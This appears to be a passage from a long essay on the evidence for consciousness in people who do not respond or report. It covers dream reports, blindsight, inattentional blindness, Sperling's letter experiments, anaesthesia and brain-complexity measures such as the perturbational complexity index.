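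Lucid dreamers seem to provide better evidence than memory. In REM sleep most muscles are paralysed, but the eyes still move. When a lucid dreamer looks left and right in her dream, her real eyes do the same. Before going to sleep, she and the experimenters agree on a pattern of eye movements, such as right, left, right, left, which she will make once she realises she is dreaming. The pattern then appears on the recording while the other signals still show that she is asleep, and after waking she confirms she made it on purpose.

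Windt considers how a determined sceptic might respond. The sceptic might say that the process that composes the story also produces the eye movements, and adds an episode in which the dreamer decides to signal. Or the sceptic might accept that lucid dreams are experiences but deny that ordinary dreams are. At least one study suggests that lucid dreaming is partly like being awake, so it may not be typical of dreaming.

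The first response is hard to accept. A sleeper who remembers an instruction, recognises when it applies and carries it out is doing what unresponsive patients do when they imagine tennis on request, and it is just as hard to believe that she does it without experience. The second response is harder to dismiss, because an ordinary dreamer cannot signal. But many people become lucid well into a dream, and it would be odd if their experience began only when they realised they were dreaming.

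Patients with REM sleep behaviour disorder, who are not paralysed during REM sleep, may punch or run in bed and afterwards describe a dream in which they did the same. Some writers have also cited this as evidence against Dennett, but it is weaker than it seems. Windt and her co-authors note that some of these patients never report dreams, and that few researchers have matched particular movements with particular reports.

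Windt doubts that any experiment could refute the cassette theory for someone who refuses to count dream reports as evidence. She defends the reports by arguing that they make the most sense if they are true. On her view, people remember dreams with the same kind of memory they use for waking life, while Dennett's theory needs a special mechanism for inserting stories. She also points to brain activity. One team scanned three people as they fell asleep, woke them about 200 times, and trained a program on brain activity recorded while they looked at photographs. The program could predict with about 60% accuracy what kinds of object the sleeper would describe, based on the activity before an awakening. Amnesic patients also report images they saw while falling asleep, although they remember very little else.

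The scanning results are compatible with both theories, since an unconscious process that composes a visual story might well use the brain's visual areas. But when someone describes in detail what seemed to happen to her, and her brain was active much as it is when such things really happen to people, the simplest explanation is Windt's, that she experienced it.

This defence works less well for people who report nothing. Windt argues that dream researchers have to trust dream reports and reports of nothing equally if they gather them under the same good conditions, because otherwise they could never say how often people dream. She may be right that the science needs this assumption, but that does not show that it is true. An experience is a good explanation for a detailed dream report, whereas a report of nothing may only mean that the person forgot. Windt allows researchers to distrust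 reports of nothing if they have independent evidence that something interfered with them, and the effect of alarms in non-REM sleep seems to be such evidence.

### Two ways to understand a white dream

White dreams are common, making up more than a third of the reports from non-REM sleep in one study. Older studies recorded only whether people recalled a dream, so they often counted someone who had a strong impression of having dreamed but remembered no details as "no recall". In the 22 studies in Stucky's review that counted white dreams separately, people reported no experience after 28% of non-REM awakenings on average. After the other 72%, they said they had been experiencing something, whether or not they could say what.

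The obvious explanation of a white dream is that the sleeper had an ordinary dream and forgot its content, but still knows that she dreamt. Similar forgetting happens in waking life, as when someone knows she had a good idea in the shower but can't remember what it was. Stucky leans towards this explanation because white dreams are more frequent in non-REM sleep than in REM sleep, and people woken from non-REM sleep may find it harder to recall what they had in mind.

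Windt, Nielsen and Thompson conjecture that some white dreams are accurate reports of a very faint experience. On this view, the sleeper can't describe any content because there was hardly any, not because it was forgotten. They see such experience as a possible step between sleep without experience and sleep with images or thoughts. In support, they note that even the dreams people recall from N2 and N3 are often static, with no movement or story, and seem to last less than a minute.

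The existing figures fit both explanations, because deep sleep could make experiences fainter, harder to remember, or both. When one team used sounds to strengthen people's slow waves, white dreams and reports of nothing became more common, but the slow waves might have weakened the experiences or people's memory of them. A better test, based on the finding about alarms, would be to wake people gently. If white dreams are forgotten dreams, people should then remember the content of many of them. If they are faint experiences, people should still have nothing to describe.

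If either explanation is correct, the sleeper was having an experience, as she reports. But she could also be wrong. People sometimes feel sure that they know a name and turn out never to have known it, and a person might likewise wake feeling that she had dreamed when she had experienced nothing. Nobody knows how often this happens, because a white dream has no details to check.

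## Denied and unreported experience in waking life

Someone who wakes and says she experienced nothing may have forgotten. People who are already awake can answer at once, so forgetting should matter less, but they too sometimes deny experiences that other evidence suggests they might have had. Some people with brain damage say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can reliably tell an X from an O shown there. Healthy people sometimes say they noticed nothing just after a large object has crossed the screen in front of them.

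### Blindsight

GY, the patient researchers have studied most, lost nearly all of the primary visual cortex in the left half of his brain in a traffic accident when he was eight. This area receives signals from the right half of the visual field. As a boy he used to walk into lamp posts. When experimenters flashed a bright white spot to his right and asked whether he saw it, he said no unless it was near the centre of his gaze, which was served by the little cortex that had survived.

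GY does much better when he has to choose. The philosopher Ian Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), describes a task in which a black circle flashed during one of two short intervals and GY had to say which, guessing if necessary. GY was often right, although he reported no awareness of the circle. He can also tell which way something is moving, almost without error in some conditions.

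Lawrence Weiskrantz, who introduced the term "blindsight", had found similar abilities in an earlier patient, DB. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, DB was poor at moving his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, but good at pointing to it.

On the standard interpretation, these patients use what is in front of them to answer but have no visual experience of it. Weiskrantz concluded that a person's performance on a task doesn't show whether she is aware of what she is responding to. If he was right, an unresponsive patient's correct answers in a scanner are weaker evidence of experience than they seem.

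Phillips thinks that GY does have visual experience in his blind field, but that it is so faint and strange that he is reluctant to call it seeing. Psychologists had a similar dispute long before anyone studied blindsight. In the 1890s Boris Sidis showed people things from so far away that they complained they couldn't see them, yet their guesses about what they were shown were well above chance. Sidis attributed the correct guesses to a second, hidden self. Later psychologists proposed that people had seen the things too dimly to say they saw them, but clearly enough to guess what they were.

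### How caution can look like blindness

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a signal in a patient's visual system averages 1.5 units when there is a light and 0 when there isn't, with a standard deviation of 1 across trials in both cases. When asked whether there was a light, the patient says "yes" if the signal is above a threshold. A threshold of 0.75, halfway between the averages, favours neither answer. A patient who is very cautious about saying "yes" might use 2.75.

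In a forced-choice task he doesn't need a threshold, because he can simply pick the interval with the stronger signal.

| | Threshold of 0.75 | Threshold of 2.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Says "yes" when there is a light | 77% | 11% |
| Says "yes" when there is no light | 23% | 0.3% |
| Picks the right interval in a forced choice | 86% | 86% |

The cautious patient denies nearly nine lights out of ten, although his visual system is just as sensitive as the other patient's. Psychologists call this kind of caution a response bias, and measure it as the distance between the threshold and the neutral point, which is 2 units in the example. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found a bias of about that size when GY answered yes or no, and almost none when he had to choose between two intervals.

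For moving objects, GY's bias fully explained why he did worse at saying yes or no than at choosing. For stationary objects it did not, and he seemed less sensitive when he answered yes or no. Phillips adopts Azzopardi and Cowey's later suggestion that GY's threshold shifts from trial to trial, which would make his vision look less sensitive than it is.

Another experiment tested whether GY could use the information flexibly. A striped pattern appeared in the upper or lower part of his blind field, and he had to choose the part where it was *not*. When the pattern had high contrast, he wrongly chose its location 62% of the time, almost as often as when he was asked to choose it (64%). The experimenters concluded that he had processed the pattern unconsciously, since he would otherwise have avoided it. Phillips suggests that GY picked the part with the stronger signal as usual, and switched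 only when he was sure he had seen the pattern, which rarely happened. This could explain the errors, though it is odd that GY would keep this strategy if one part looked even slightly different to him. The errors are also puzzling if the information was unconscious, because he could use it to make a deliberate choice in the ordinary task.

### Caution in answering or a threshold for experience

Michel and Lau reply in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* that this kind of caution does not explain all the results. In one experiment, researchers used weaker stimuli on GY's good side so that he did equally well on both sides. He still reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side but only 3% on the blind side.

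Phillips answers that two people can perform a task equally well while seeing quite different things. A colour-blind driver can recognise a red light by its position. GY may likewise have relied on an odd impression in his blind field that he would not describe as awareness of the stimulus.

But GY bet money on his answers as willingly on the blind side as on the good side, so Michel and Lau doubt that he was being cautious. They also think it matters that his bets distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well on the blind side. If he had faint experiences there, one might expect him to have learned to use them after years of such studies. His willingness to bet is weaker evidence than his poor bets, because someone can be confident that his guesses are usually right and still hesitate to say he sees anything.

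Their deeper objection is that a threshold might determine what a person experiences, as well as what he says. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, but people do not have a faint experience of an elephant each time. Perhaps a signal must reach a certain strength to produce any experience, and brain damage has made GY's visual system require a much stronger one. The cautious patient's answers in the table would be the same whether the threshold of 2.75 applied to his willingness to say "yes" or to his having an experience.

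There is evidence that changes in experience can look like response bias. When people hear two beeps during a single flash, they often seem to see two flashes. Statistically, this appears as a shift in their threshold, though what they see has changed. Michel and Lau allow that patients may also be cautious, but argue that one cannot tell from a measured bias alone which kind of threshold is responsible.

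Patients' answers also depend on how the question is worded. When experimenters asked GY to say when he was "aware" of something, instead of when he "saw" it, he responded across nearly all of his blind field. *The nature of blindsight*, a 2022 review, reports that some other patients also do better when the instructions mention awareness. This supports Phillips, but Michel and Lau reply that a vague sense that something happened cannot explain how a patient knows whether a line is horizontal or vertical. The experience would have to include the line's direction.

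In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) replicated the usual blindsight findings in a patient called GR, but a further experiment suggested that she had degraded conscious vision. In *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) asked a patient called SL to describe her awareness in more than one way. Phillips cites her answers as evidence that blindsight is degraded conscious vision, but Michel and Lau point out that she reported awareness more than half the time while doing no better than chance in four of five tasks. Her awareness could hardly have helped her in those four tasks.

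Both sides accept that some patients are aware of some things in their blind fields, especially fast movement, but they disagree about faint, stationary patterns. A patient's "no" is poor evidence that he has no visual experience at all, but his correct guesses about a feature do not show that he experiences it.

### Missing an object in plain view

People with undamaged brains can also deny seeing something obvious. In one experiment, people count passes in a film of a basketball game, and about half fail to report a woman in a gorilla suit who walks through it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and many have taken it to show that people don't experience things they are not attending to.

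That conclusion relies on people's answers to questions such as "Did you notice anything unusual?", and those answers may be biased too. A person might be unsure whether what she saw counts as unusual, or worry that admitting she saw it will make her look inattentive to the counting. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) tested for this bias in five online experiments with about 25,000 people, reported in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*.

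In the simplest experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared to the left or right for a fifth of a second. Of 374 people, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told these 107 that there had been a line and asked which side it was on. 63.6% answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a larger version, even the 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group.

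The group result does not show that everyone who denied noticing the line had seen it. If about 27% of the 107 knew where it was and the rest guessed, about 63.6% of the answers would still be correct. A wrong answer also does not prove that someone saw nothing, since they may have seen the line too poorly to locate it.

In another experiment, an orange or green shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges. Those who denied noticing the shape were slightly better than chance at naming its colour and form, but not at saying which side it had been on. Their scores equal about 52% correct for colour and 55% for form, if people had no preference for either answer. The large sample makes luck an unlikely explanation, but most of these people could still have seen nothing.

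To measure caution, Nartker and colleagues also asked people who had not been shown an extra object whether they had noticed one. In the five-second experiment, 7% of them said yes, compared with 71% of people who had been shown one. Under the model used in the table, people with no bias would have said yes about 84% of the time when there was an object and 16% of the time when there wasn't. Caution would then explain 13 percentage points of the 29% who were shown an object but said they hadn't noticed it, and weak or absent signals would explain the rest.

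Like blindsight, these results could reflect unconscious processing. Nartker and colleagues tentatively conclude that a deliberate, correct judgement about an object is evidence of conscious perception unless there is a good reason to think otherwise. *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception*, however, warns that researchers may miss unconscious perception if they treat every sign that a person might have seen something as evidence of experience.

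*Using virtual reality to induce multi-trial inattentional blindness* (Hirschhorn, Biderman and colleagues, 2024) found less sign that people had seen what they denied seeing. Participants rode through a virtual city on top of a bus and followed one of three flying bees. The bees flew in front of bus stops that displayed a photograph. After each ride, participants said whether they had seen the photograph and tried to pick it out from four options. On most rides they said they had not seen it, although they had looked towards it for seconds, and they then picked no better than chance. Recognising a photograph may be harder than saying whether a line was on the left, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict.

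### Not seeing, or seeing and forgetting

In 1999 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe proposed that people who fail to report an unexpected object may have seen it and immediately forgotten it. He called this inattentional amnesia. The man who misses the gorilla would then have experienced it for a moment without forming a memory he could report.

People may be unable to report an experience even when they are asked about it almost at once. In one set of experiments, people repeatedly found a target by one of its features, such as being the only letter. When the experimenters unexpectedly asked which letter it had been, many could not say. They must have processed the letter to find it, and they presumably saw it, but they had not kept its identity in memory. A sceptic could still say that they had experienced seeing a letter without experiencing which letter it was.

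*Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) describes drivers in a simulator who sometimes failed to report an approaching motorcycle even after looking straight at it. This happened more often when they had moved their heads several times since looking at it, so they may have seen the motorcycle and then forgotten it while looking elsewhere. The paper distinguishes forgetting from five other cases in which a driver might also say "I didn't see it": being unsure what one saw, failing to notice it, seeing it only as a blur, processing it unconsciously, and not processing it at all.

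If people see an object but forget it within seconds, more of them should report it when asked sooner. Hirschhorn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which changing the delay before the question made no difference to how likely people were to say they had noticed the object. They also cite an experiment in which people who had already missed one unexpected object had to press a key as soon as anything else unexpected appeared. Thirteen out of 100 missed a new object, which forgetting over several seconds cannot explain, because they could have reported it while it was still on the screen.

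People who deny noticing an object may still have experienced it without noticing it, or forgotten it from moment to moment. Block prefers to call the object inaccessible, meaning that people experience it but cannot think about it or report it. Questioning people immediately cannot test this, because they have to notice the object to answer. The results of Nartker and colleagues count against a different claim, that people who deny noticing something keep no information about it that they could report.

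### Sperling's letters

In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling briefly showed people a grid of letters. *Does spatial attention modulate sensory memory?* describes a version with twelve letters in a four-by-three grid. According to *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, people usually said they had seen all the letters, but could name only three to five.

Sperling then waited until the letters had disappeared before giving a cue that told them which row to report. They could name at least three of the four letters in that row. Since they did not know in advance which row he would ask about, they must have had information about most of the letters in every row, which makes roughly nine of the twelve. A teacher can similarly find out how much of a book her students know by waiting until they have closed it, then picking a chapter to ask about. The extra information is mostly gone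 if the cue comes a second late.

Block uses this result to argue that people experience more than they can report.

1. People say that they saw all the letters.
2. The cue shows that detailed information about most of them was still in the brain after they disappeared.
3. The simplest explanation is that people are right, and experienced the shapes of most of the letters.
4. They can get only about four letters into the system that they use for reasoning and report.
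5. So their experience included more than they could access.

Philosophers call this the overflow argument. The third step is the most doubtful. A person can see that a page is covered with print without seeing which words are on it. People in Sperling's experiment may likewise have experienced a grid of letters but the details of only a few. Their brains could have stored the other details unconsciously until the cue made some of them conscious. Their report that they saw "all the letters" would still be true, because they saw that every position contained a letter.

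Sid Kouider and his co-workers tested whether people experience every letter in detail by changing letters outside the row they were attending to. People who do should notice when a letter is rotated. According to *We See More Than We Can Report* (2014), people made errors about rotated letters 10% to 15% of the time. Block replies that the letters were faint and partly masked, so people may have had less detailed information than in Sperling's experiment. He adds that they might have experienced a rotated letter for a moment and forgotten it. This second reply protects Block's argument but makes it harder to test, because any failure to notice a change could be due to forgetting.

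Even if people did experience all twelve letters in detail, they could have reported any one of them with the right cue in time, though not all of them. Sperling's experiment might therefore show that people experience more than they take in at once, without showing that they have experiences they could never report. *Grand Challenges in Consciousness Research Across Perception, Cognition, Self, and Emotion* cites Morten Overgaard's view that overflow is possible but that existing data don't demonstrate it.

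The argument challenges theories that say an experience is conscious only if the person has something like a thought about it. If people experience letters that they have no thoughts about, that counts against these theories. Brown (2014), in *Consciousness doesn't overflow cognition*, defends such a theory and rejects Block's conclusion.

### Dennett and Kinsbourne's two stories

Wolfe's forgotten gorilla and the unconscious letters illustrate the general problem of telling whether someone had an experience and forgot it or never had it. In 1992 Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne argued that, over very short periods, there may be no fact about which happened.

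When a disc appears briefly on a screen and a ring that fits closely around it appears immediately afterwards, people often report seeing only the ring. According to what Dennett and Kinsbourne call the Orwellian story, the viewer experiences the disc, but the ring then erases the memory of it, as the government in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* rewrites history. According to the Stalinesque story, the ring changes the processing early enough that the viewer never experiences the disc. The name refers to Stalin's show trials, which presented invented events from the start.

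*The Logic of Appearance* describes another example, involving apparent movement. A red spot appears for about 150 milliseconds, and 50 milliseconds after it goes out, a green spot appears somewhere else. People report one spot that moves and changes colour about halfway. But the brain has no information about the second colour until the green spot appears. Perhaps it delays the experience until it has that information, and then produces a smooth movement. Or perhaps the person experiences two separate spots and then remembers a movement that she never experienced.

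She can't tell which happened, because she remembers the same thing in both cases. Dennett and Kinsbourne add that supporters of the two stories could agree about when each brain process took place and still disagree about whether the change happened before or after she became conscious of the spots. They conclude that this question has no answer. In their view, the brain processes different features at different times and places, and the result doesn't become conscious at any single point.

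Their argument depends heavily on that last claim. If researchers found that some kind of brain activity always begins when an experience does, they could check whether the disc had produced that activity before the ring took effect. The question may be unanswered today only because nobody has found such a marker. People can also forget pains they have had, so a woman's inability to remember what happened does not settle the question either.

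A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. Experience may begin gradually, so there may be no exact moment at which it starts. If people arrive at a party over half an hour, there is no exact second when it began, though it was certainly going on at midnight. Asking whether the ring came before or after the experience of the disc may be like asking whether someone arrived before or after the party began. If so, the question would sometimes have no answer, even for someone who knew everything about the brain.

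Stephen Fleming and Matthias Michel argue that consciousness must be slow because later events can change what people report about earlier ones. In *Postdiction and the speed of consciousness*, Phillips replies that this does not follow, because the person could have had a fast experience first and then misremembered it.

### Hours of anaesthesia or sleep

If a patient forgets an hour of surgery, there can still be a fact about whether she suffered during it. In his essay on pain, Dennett took it for granted that a patient given curare and a drug that erased her memory afterwards would feel every cut. He also thought that a good theory of the brain might one day show whether dreams are experiences.

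Over longer periods, an experience has time to affect other things. A patient in pain may wish that the surgeon would stop, wonder how long the surgery will last, and squeeze a free hand when someone asks if it hurts. None of this would happen if she had felt nothing and only seemed to remember pain afterwards. The difference exists in her brain at the time, even if nobody records it and she later forgets. The drinkers who could describe a toy two minutes after seeing it were in a similar position.

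Whether Dennett and Kinsbourne's argument applies to an operation depends on how long each experience can have effects before it disappears, not on how long the operation lasts. Some anaesthetics might erase every moment almost as soon as it occurs, as Brazier suggested. An hour under such a drug could consist of thousands of short moments, each as hard to classify as the disc, and the argument might then apply to the whole hour. It would not apply to a patient who can hold a question in mind long enough to answer it, or to a dreamer who runs from someone she saw earlier in the dream.

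Nilsen and colleagues suggest that caution may also stop people from mentioning vague experiences after sleep and anaesthesia, the same reason Phillips gives in the case of blindsight.

### Experiments without reports

To report an experience, people have to notice it, decide how to describe it and press a button. Some of the brain activity that researchers associate with experience may therefore come from reporting the experience rather than having it.

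Researchers can separate experience from reporting by showing a different picture to each eye. People usually see one picture for a few seconds, then the other, although neither picture changes. In 2014 Stefan Frässle and his co-workers used patterns that moved in opposite directions. People's eyes drifted in the direction of whichever pattern they were seeing, so the researchers could tell when the experience changed without asking. Activity in the front of the brain was much greater when people pressed buttons to report the changes than when they only watched. Much of that activity was therefore probably related to reporting, though the experiment could not show that the front of the brain contributes nothing to experience.

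Researchers can trust the eye movements because they match what people say when asked, so such experiments still rely on reports, though ones collected on different occasions. The same eye movements in an anaesthetised patient would be much weaker evidence, because nobody has compared them with reports from people in that state.

These experiments also do not show experience without access. Someone who watches the patterns in silence could say what she sees if asked, and she may well be thinking about it. Phillips (2018) considers them along with experiments like Sperling's in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*. The puzzle is that researchers usually learn about an experience because someone has access to it, so it is hard to find out whether experiences can occur without access.

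### Experience that nobody could ever report

Michael Cohen and Dennett argued in 2011 that science cannot study experience that is cut off from every function. They imagined a surgeon who disconnects the colour-processing area of a patient's brain from the other areas but keeps it active. When the patient looks at a red apple, this area responds just as it did before the operation, but he says he sees the apple and no colour. He can't name its colour, match it to another red thing or feel anything about it.

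Some theories locate the experience of colour in activity within the visual areas. If one of them is right, this patient might be experiencing red even though he sincerely denies it. Cohen and Dennett object that nothing he says or does, and no further experiment, could support this claim. They think a theory that allows such experiences is outside science because it can't be tested on this point.

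A realist about experience can reply that facts do not depend on anyone's ability to discover them. There was an exact number of leaves on the trees in Kent at noon on 1 June 1066, though nobody will ever know what it was. Similarly, there could be a fact about whether the disconnected area produces an experience, even if nobody can discover it. Denying this because the claim is untestable would repeat Hempel's mistake about toothache, which was to identify a fact with the ways of checking it.

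Cohen and Dennett could reply that someone could have counted the leaves in 1066, but nobody, including the patient, could ever have detected his experience of red. It isn't clear whose experience it would be, since he has no access to it. This makes the supposed experience stranger but doesn't show that it is impossible. Cohen and Dennett's conclusion about science doesn't require it to be impossible, and a realist could accept that scientists should ignore experiences they can't detect.

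In *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*, Nicholas Shea (2012) offers the realist a more ambitious reply. He proposes to study experience as scientists study natural kinds such as water. People first identified water as a liquid, but once scientists understood what it was made of, they could recognise ice as the same substance. Researchers might likewise start with experiences that people report, discover what these have in common in the brain, and then look for it in cases where people can't report. If they found it in the disconnected colour area, they would have evidence that the patient was experiencing red.

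Researchers start only with experiences that people can report. These probably share both whatever produces experience and whatever makes it available for report. If the colour area has only some of the shared features, researchers have to decide which ones matter, and the reports do not show which. Phillips also considers this approach and thinks the puzzle remains. Shea's method would work better if some features occurred together so regularly, and explained so much about experience, that the others seemed only to aid reporting. Nobody has yet found a set of features that most researchers accept as meeting this condition.

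## What can justify an inference to experience from outside

A patient who squeezes a hand to say that she is in pain gives good evidence that she is having experiences. If she lies still and later remembers nothing, that is weaker evidence that she was unconscious, because she may have been paralysed or dreaming and then forgotten the experience. Nilsen and colleagues conclude that researchers can be much more confident that someone is conscious than that someone isn't. They make an exception for brain death, but for many other states called unconscious, they would prefer researchers to say that they don't know whether the person is conscious.

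It is harder to show that a person is unconscious than that she is conscious, partly for a logical reason. She is conscious if she has any experience, even a vague ache, and unconscious only if she has none. Similarly, a photograph of one owl proves that there are owls in a wood, but a night without seeing any is weaker evidence that there are none, and how weak depends on how well the birdwatcher searched. Watching a patient for movements and questioning her afterwards is often a poor way to search for experience. Recording her brain activity might be better if researchers knew what to look for.

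### Calibrating a measure on states assumed to be unconscious

Nilsen and colleagues count more than 200 measures of consciousness that researchers had tried on EEG recordings over about fifteen years. A typical study compares people who are awake with people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia, which can make the reasoning circular.

1. The researchers assume that the sleepers and anaesthetised patients are unconscious, because they do not respond and often report nothing afterwards.
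2. They find a measure that is high in the people who are awake and low in the others.
3. They set a cutoff between the two groups.
4. They cite the low values as evidence that people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia are unconscious.

The fourth step only repeats the assumption made in the first. If half of the sleepers had dreamed and then forgotten their dreams, the researchers could have found the same measure and set the same cutoff, and would have classified every dreamer as unconscious.

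Repeating a study doesn't test an assumption that every team makes. Sarasso, Casali and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and complexity*, reviewed 182 studies that measured the complexity of brain activity. Complexity was higher in the conscious condition in every study that compared consciousness with its absence. But they defined absence as no reports, immediate or delayed, and no behavioural signs. The studies therefore show that complexity is higher in people who respond or report than in people who do neither, some of whom may have had experiences.

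In *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, the philosopher Matthias Michel calls the general difficulty the problem of coordination: how to know whether a procedure measures what it is supposed to measure. The makers of early thermometers faced it too, since they needed some other way of measuring temperature to check that mercury expands evenly with it.

Researchers can still learn that a measure is unreliable by trying it on people who are known to be conscious. Anaesthetists' monitors compute a number called the bispectral index from the EEG, and a low number is supposed to mean deep anaesthesia. Nilsen and colleagues note that the index failed to show that the paralysed volunteers in the study by Schuller's team were awake, although the volunteers had received no anaesthetic. Slow brain waves are also an unreliable sign of unconsciousness. According to Sarasso and colleagues, people who have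 taken the drug atropine can have large, persistent slow waves while conscious. These findings avoid the circle because they rely on good evidence that the people were conscious.

### The perturbational complexity index

Casali (2013) introduced the best-tested measure of complexity, the perturbational complexity index, in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. The index builds on the experiments in which researchers send a pulse into the cortex and watch how far the response spreads. A patient does not have to hear, understand or do anything.

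The idea behind the index comes from Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman, who argued in 1998 that every experience is unified and differs from a huge number of other possible experiences. They inferred that the brain activity behind an experience must likewise involve many areas that influence one another but do different things.

1. They hold a magnetic coil against the head and deliver a pulse to a small area of cortex, repeating this about 150 times and averaging the EEG responses.
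2. From the recordings at the scalp, they estimate which parts of the cortex responded and when, during the first 300 milliseconds.
3. They draw up a grid with a row for each place and a column for each moment, and enter 1 where there was a significant response and 0 where there was not.
4. They compress the grid, much as a computer compresses a file, to find out how much information it contains.
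5. They adjust the result for the proportion of 1s, so that a completely random grid would score about 1.

A photograph of a clear sky compresses into a smaller file than one of a crowd because most of the sky looks the same. If the pulse affects only one spot, the grid is nearly all 0s and compresses well. It also compresses well if the whole cortex switches on and off together, because the rows are then nearly identical. The index is high only if the pulse affects many areas and they respond in different ways. One healthy volunteer scored 0.51 when awake. In non-REM sleep, the same pulse produced a small local response and a score of 0.21. A stronger pulse affected much of the cortex, but so uniformly that the score was only 0.23.

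The table shows the range of values that Casali reports for each group.

| State | Index |
|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 0.44–0.67 |
| Light propofol sedation | 0.34–0.42 |
| Non-REM sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Deep sedation with midazolam | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol anaesthesia | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon anaesthesia | 0.12–0.31 |
| Locked-in syndrome (2 patients) | 0.51–0.62 |
| Minimally conscious state | 0.32–0.49 |
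| Vegetative state (6 patients) | 0.19–0.31 |

The two patients with locked-in syndrome could communicate only by moving their eyes up and down, yet their index values were as high as those of healthy people. The index therefore does not simply measure how much a person can move.

The low values are harder to interpret. The researchers judged people under anaesthesia unconscious when they no longer responded to gentle shaking or painful stimuli. They also treated non-REM sleep as loss of consciousness, though people woken from even its deepest stage describe an experience about half the time. Some of the people with low values may therefore have been dreaming. The six vegetative patients had values in the same range as the sleepers and anaesthetised volunteers, so they were probably unconscious if those people were.

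### Checking the index against reports

Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015), in *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*, found that the index can remain high in people who are unresponsive. They gave each drug to a group of six healthy volunteers until they could not be roused, measured the index, and asked about their experiences afterwards. The average was 0.24 under propofol and 0.17 under xenon, but 0.44 under ketamine, close to the ketamine group's waking average of 0.48. Only the volunteers given ketamine reported dreams.

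People in all three groups were unresponsive, but the index was high in the group who could later say they had been dreaming. It therefore wasn't measuring only responsiveness. This is good evidence that complex brain activity can accompany experience in someone who doesn't respond.

The reports of no experience are less convincing. Sarasso, Boly and their co-workers think it unlikely that all twelve people in the propofol and xenon groups forgot their dreams, because they were healthy, had received only one drug and answered questions within minutes of recovering. But propofol itself impairs memory, so a healthy memory beforehand is weak evidence against forgetting. One volunteer in the xenon group also had the impression of having felt something just before waking but could not say what, which sleep researchers would classify as a white dream.

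Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) ran a larger test in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, using 150 healthy people and brain-injured patients who could say whether they had been having experiences. A single cutoff separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error. Some of this success was to be expected, because the researchers had chosen the cutoff to separate these same people. The "unconscious" group also depended on reports of no experience, which are better evidence than a lack of response but do not rule out that people had experiences and forgot them.

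Casarotto and colleagues then applied the cutoff to patients who could not communicate. Of 38 minimally conscious patients, 36 (94.7%) scored above it. The other two scored below it, although they had shown signs of awareness at the bedside. Unless doctors had misread those signs or the two patients were unconscious during the test, a low score does not prove that a patient is unconscious.

Nine of 43 vegetative patients had high scores. Casarotto and colleagues say that these nine may retain a capacity for consciousness that does not show in their behaviour. The inference is reasonable because people who were awake, dreaming or on ketamine had high scores and reported experience. It is less secure than it would be for a healthy volunteer, since an injured brain might produce complex responses without the other things that experience requires. The brains of the other 34 patients responded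 like those of people in deep sleep or under propofol.

Simple experiences might also be hard to detect with this index. If some white dreams are experiences with almost no content, brain activity during them might be less complex than during a vivid dream. The index could then often miss them, even if it works well for dreams that people can describe.

The index does not depend on hearing or language, which is still an advantage over tests that rely on spoken commands. *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* describes a first use of the index in a critically ill patient soon after a brain injury, when other assessments suggested a vegetative state.

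### Experience and connection to the surroundings

An awake person differs from an unresponsive patient in many ways besides having experiences. The awake person notices what is happening around her, remembers it, and can decide to move. A brain measure that distinguishes the two might depend on any of these differences.

To separate experience from awareness of surroundings, researchers can wake the same person many times from sleep or from sedation with a single drug, ask about both each time, and examine the brain activity just before waking. *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, a review, describes a study in which Casey's team did this during sleep and during sedation with dexmedetomidine and propofol. They recorded from 256 electrodes and analysed the last twenty seconds before each awakening. Slow waves were stronger in people who were dreaming and disconnected from their surroundings than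 in people who were aware of their surroundings.

A slow wave could therefore be a sign that someone is no longer aware of her surroundings, even if she is dreaming. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* reports that many other resting EEG measures that researchers had taken as markers of unconsciousness were also associated with connectedness in studies of this kind, and that none was specific to experience. If one of these measures falls during an operation, the patient may have stopped having experiences, or she may still be having them but no longer hear the surgeon.

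Responses to a pulse may separate the two better. In *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia*, alpha, one rhythm in the response, was weaker in REM sleep and under ketamine than in waking. Low gamma, a faster rhythm, was weaker in non-REM sleep and under propofol, when people were presumed to be unconscious. The findings held in people whom researchers repeatedly woke from non-REM sleep and asked about dreams. Comparing people within one stage of sleep removes many differences between sleep and waking, but the two kinds of report could still differ because of memory.

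The evidence is still limited. *Dreaming during anaesthesia* found only seven studies that had looked for brain activity associated with dreaming under anaesthetics.

### Extending the inference from human cases

If no single measure can be checked directly, researchers can compare many imperfect ones, as Bayne, Seth and colleagues propose in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*. One test they discuss records a patient's brain activity while she listens to a film's soundtrack, to see whether she follows the story. Another measures whether she sniffs differently at pleasant and unpleasant smells. A third checks for a late brain response, the P3b, when a sequence of sounds breaks a pattern.

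These tests could all be wrong, but probably not in the same way. Researchers can give them to the same people and see which results go together, look for a mechanism that explains the pattern, drop or improve the tests that don't fit, and start again. This is a version of Shea's proposal to treat experience as a natural kind, like water. Shea and Tim Bayne had earlier suggested this approach for vegetative patients. People tested thermometers in a similar way, by comparing instruments of different designs and trusting those that agreed.

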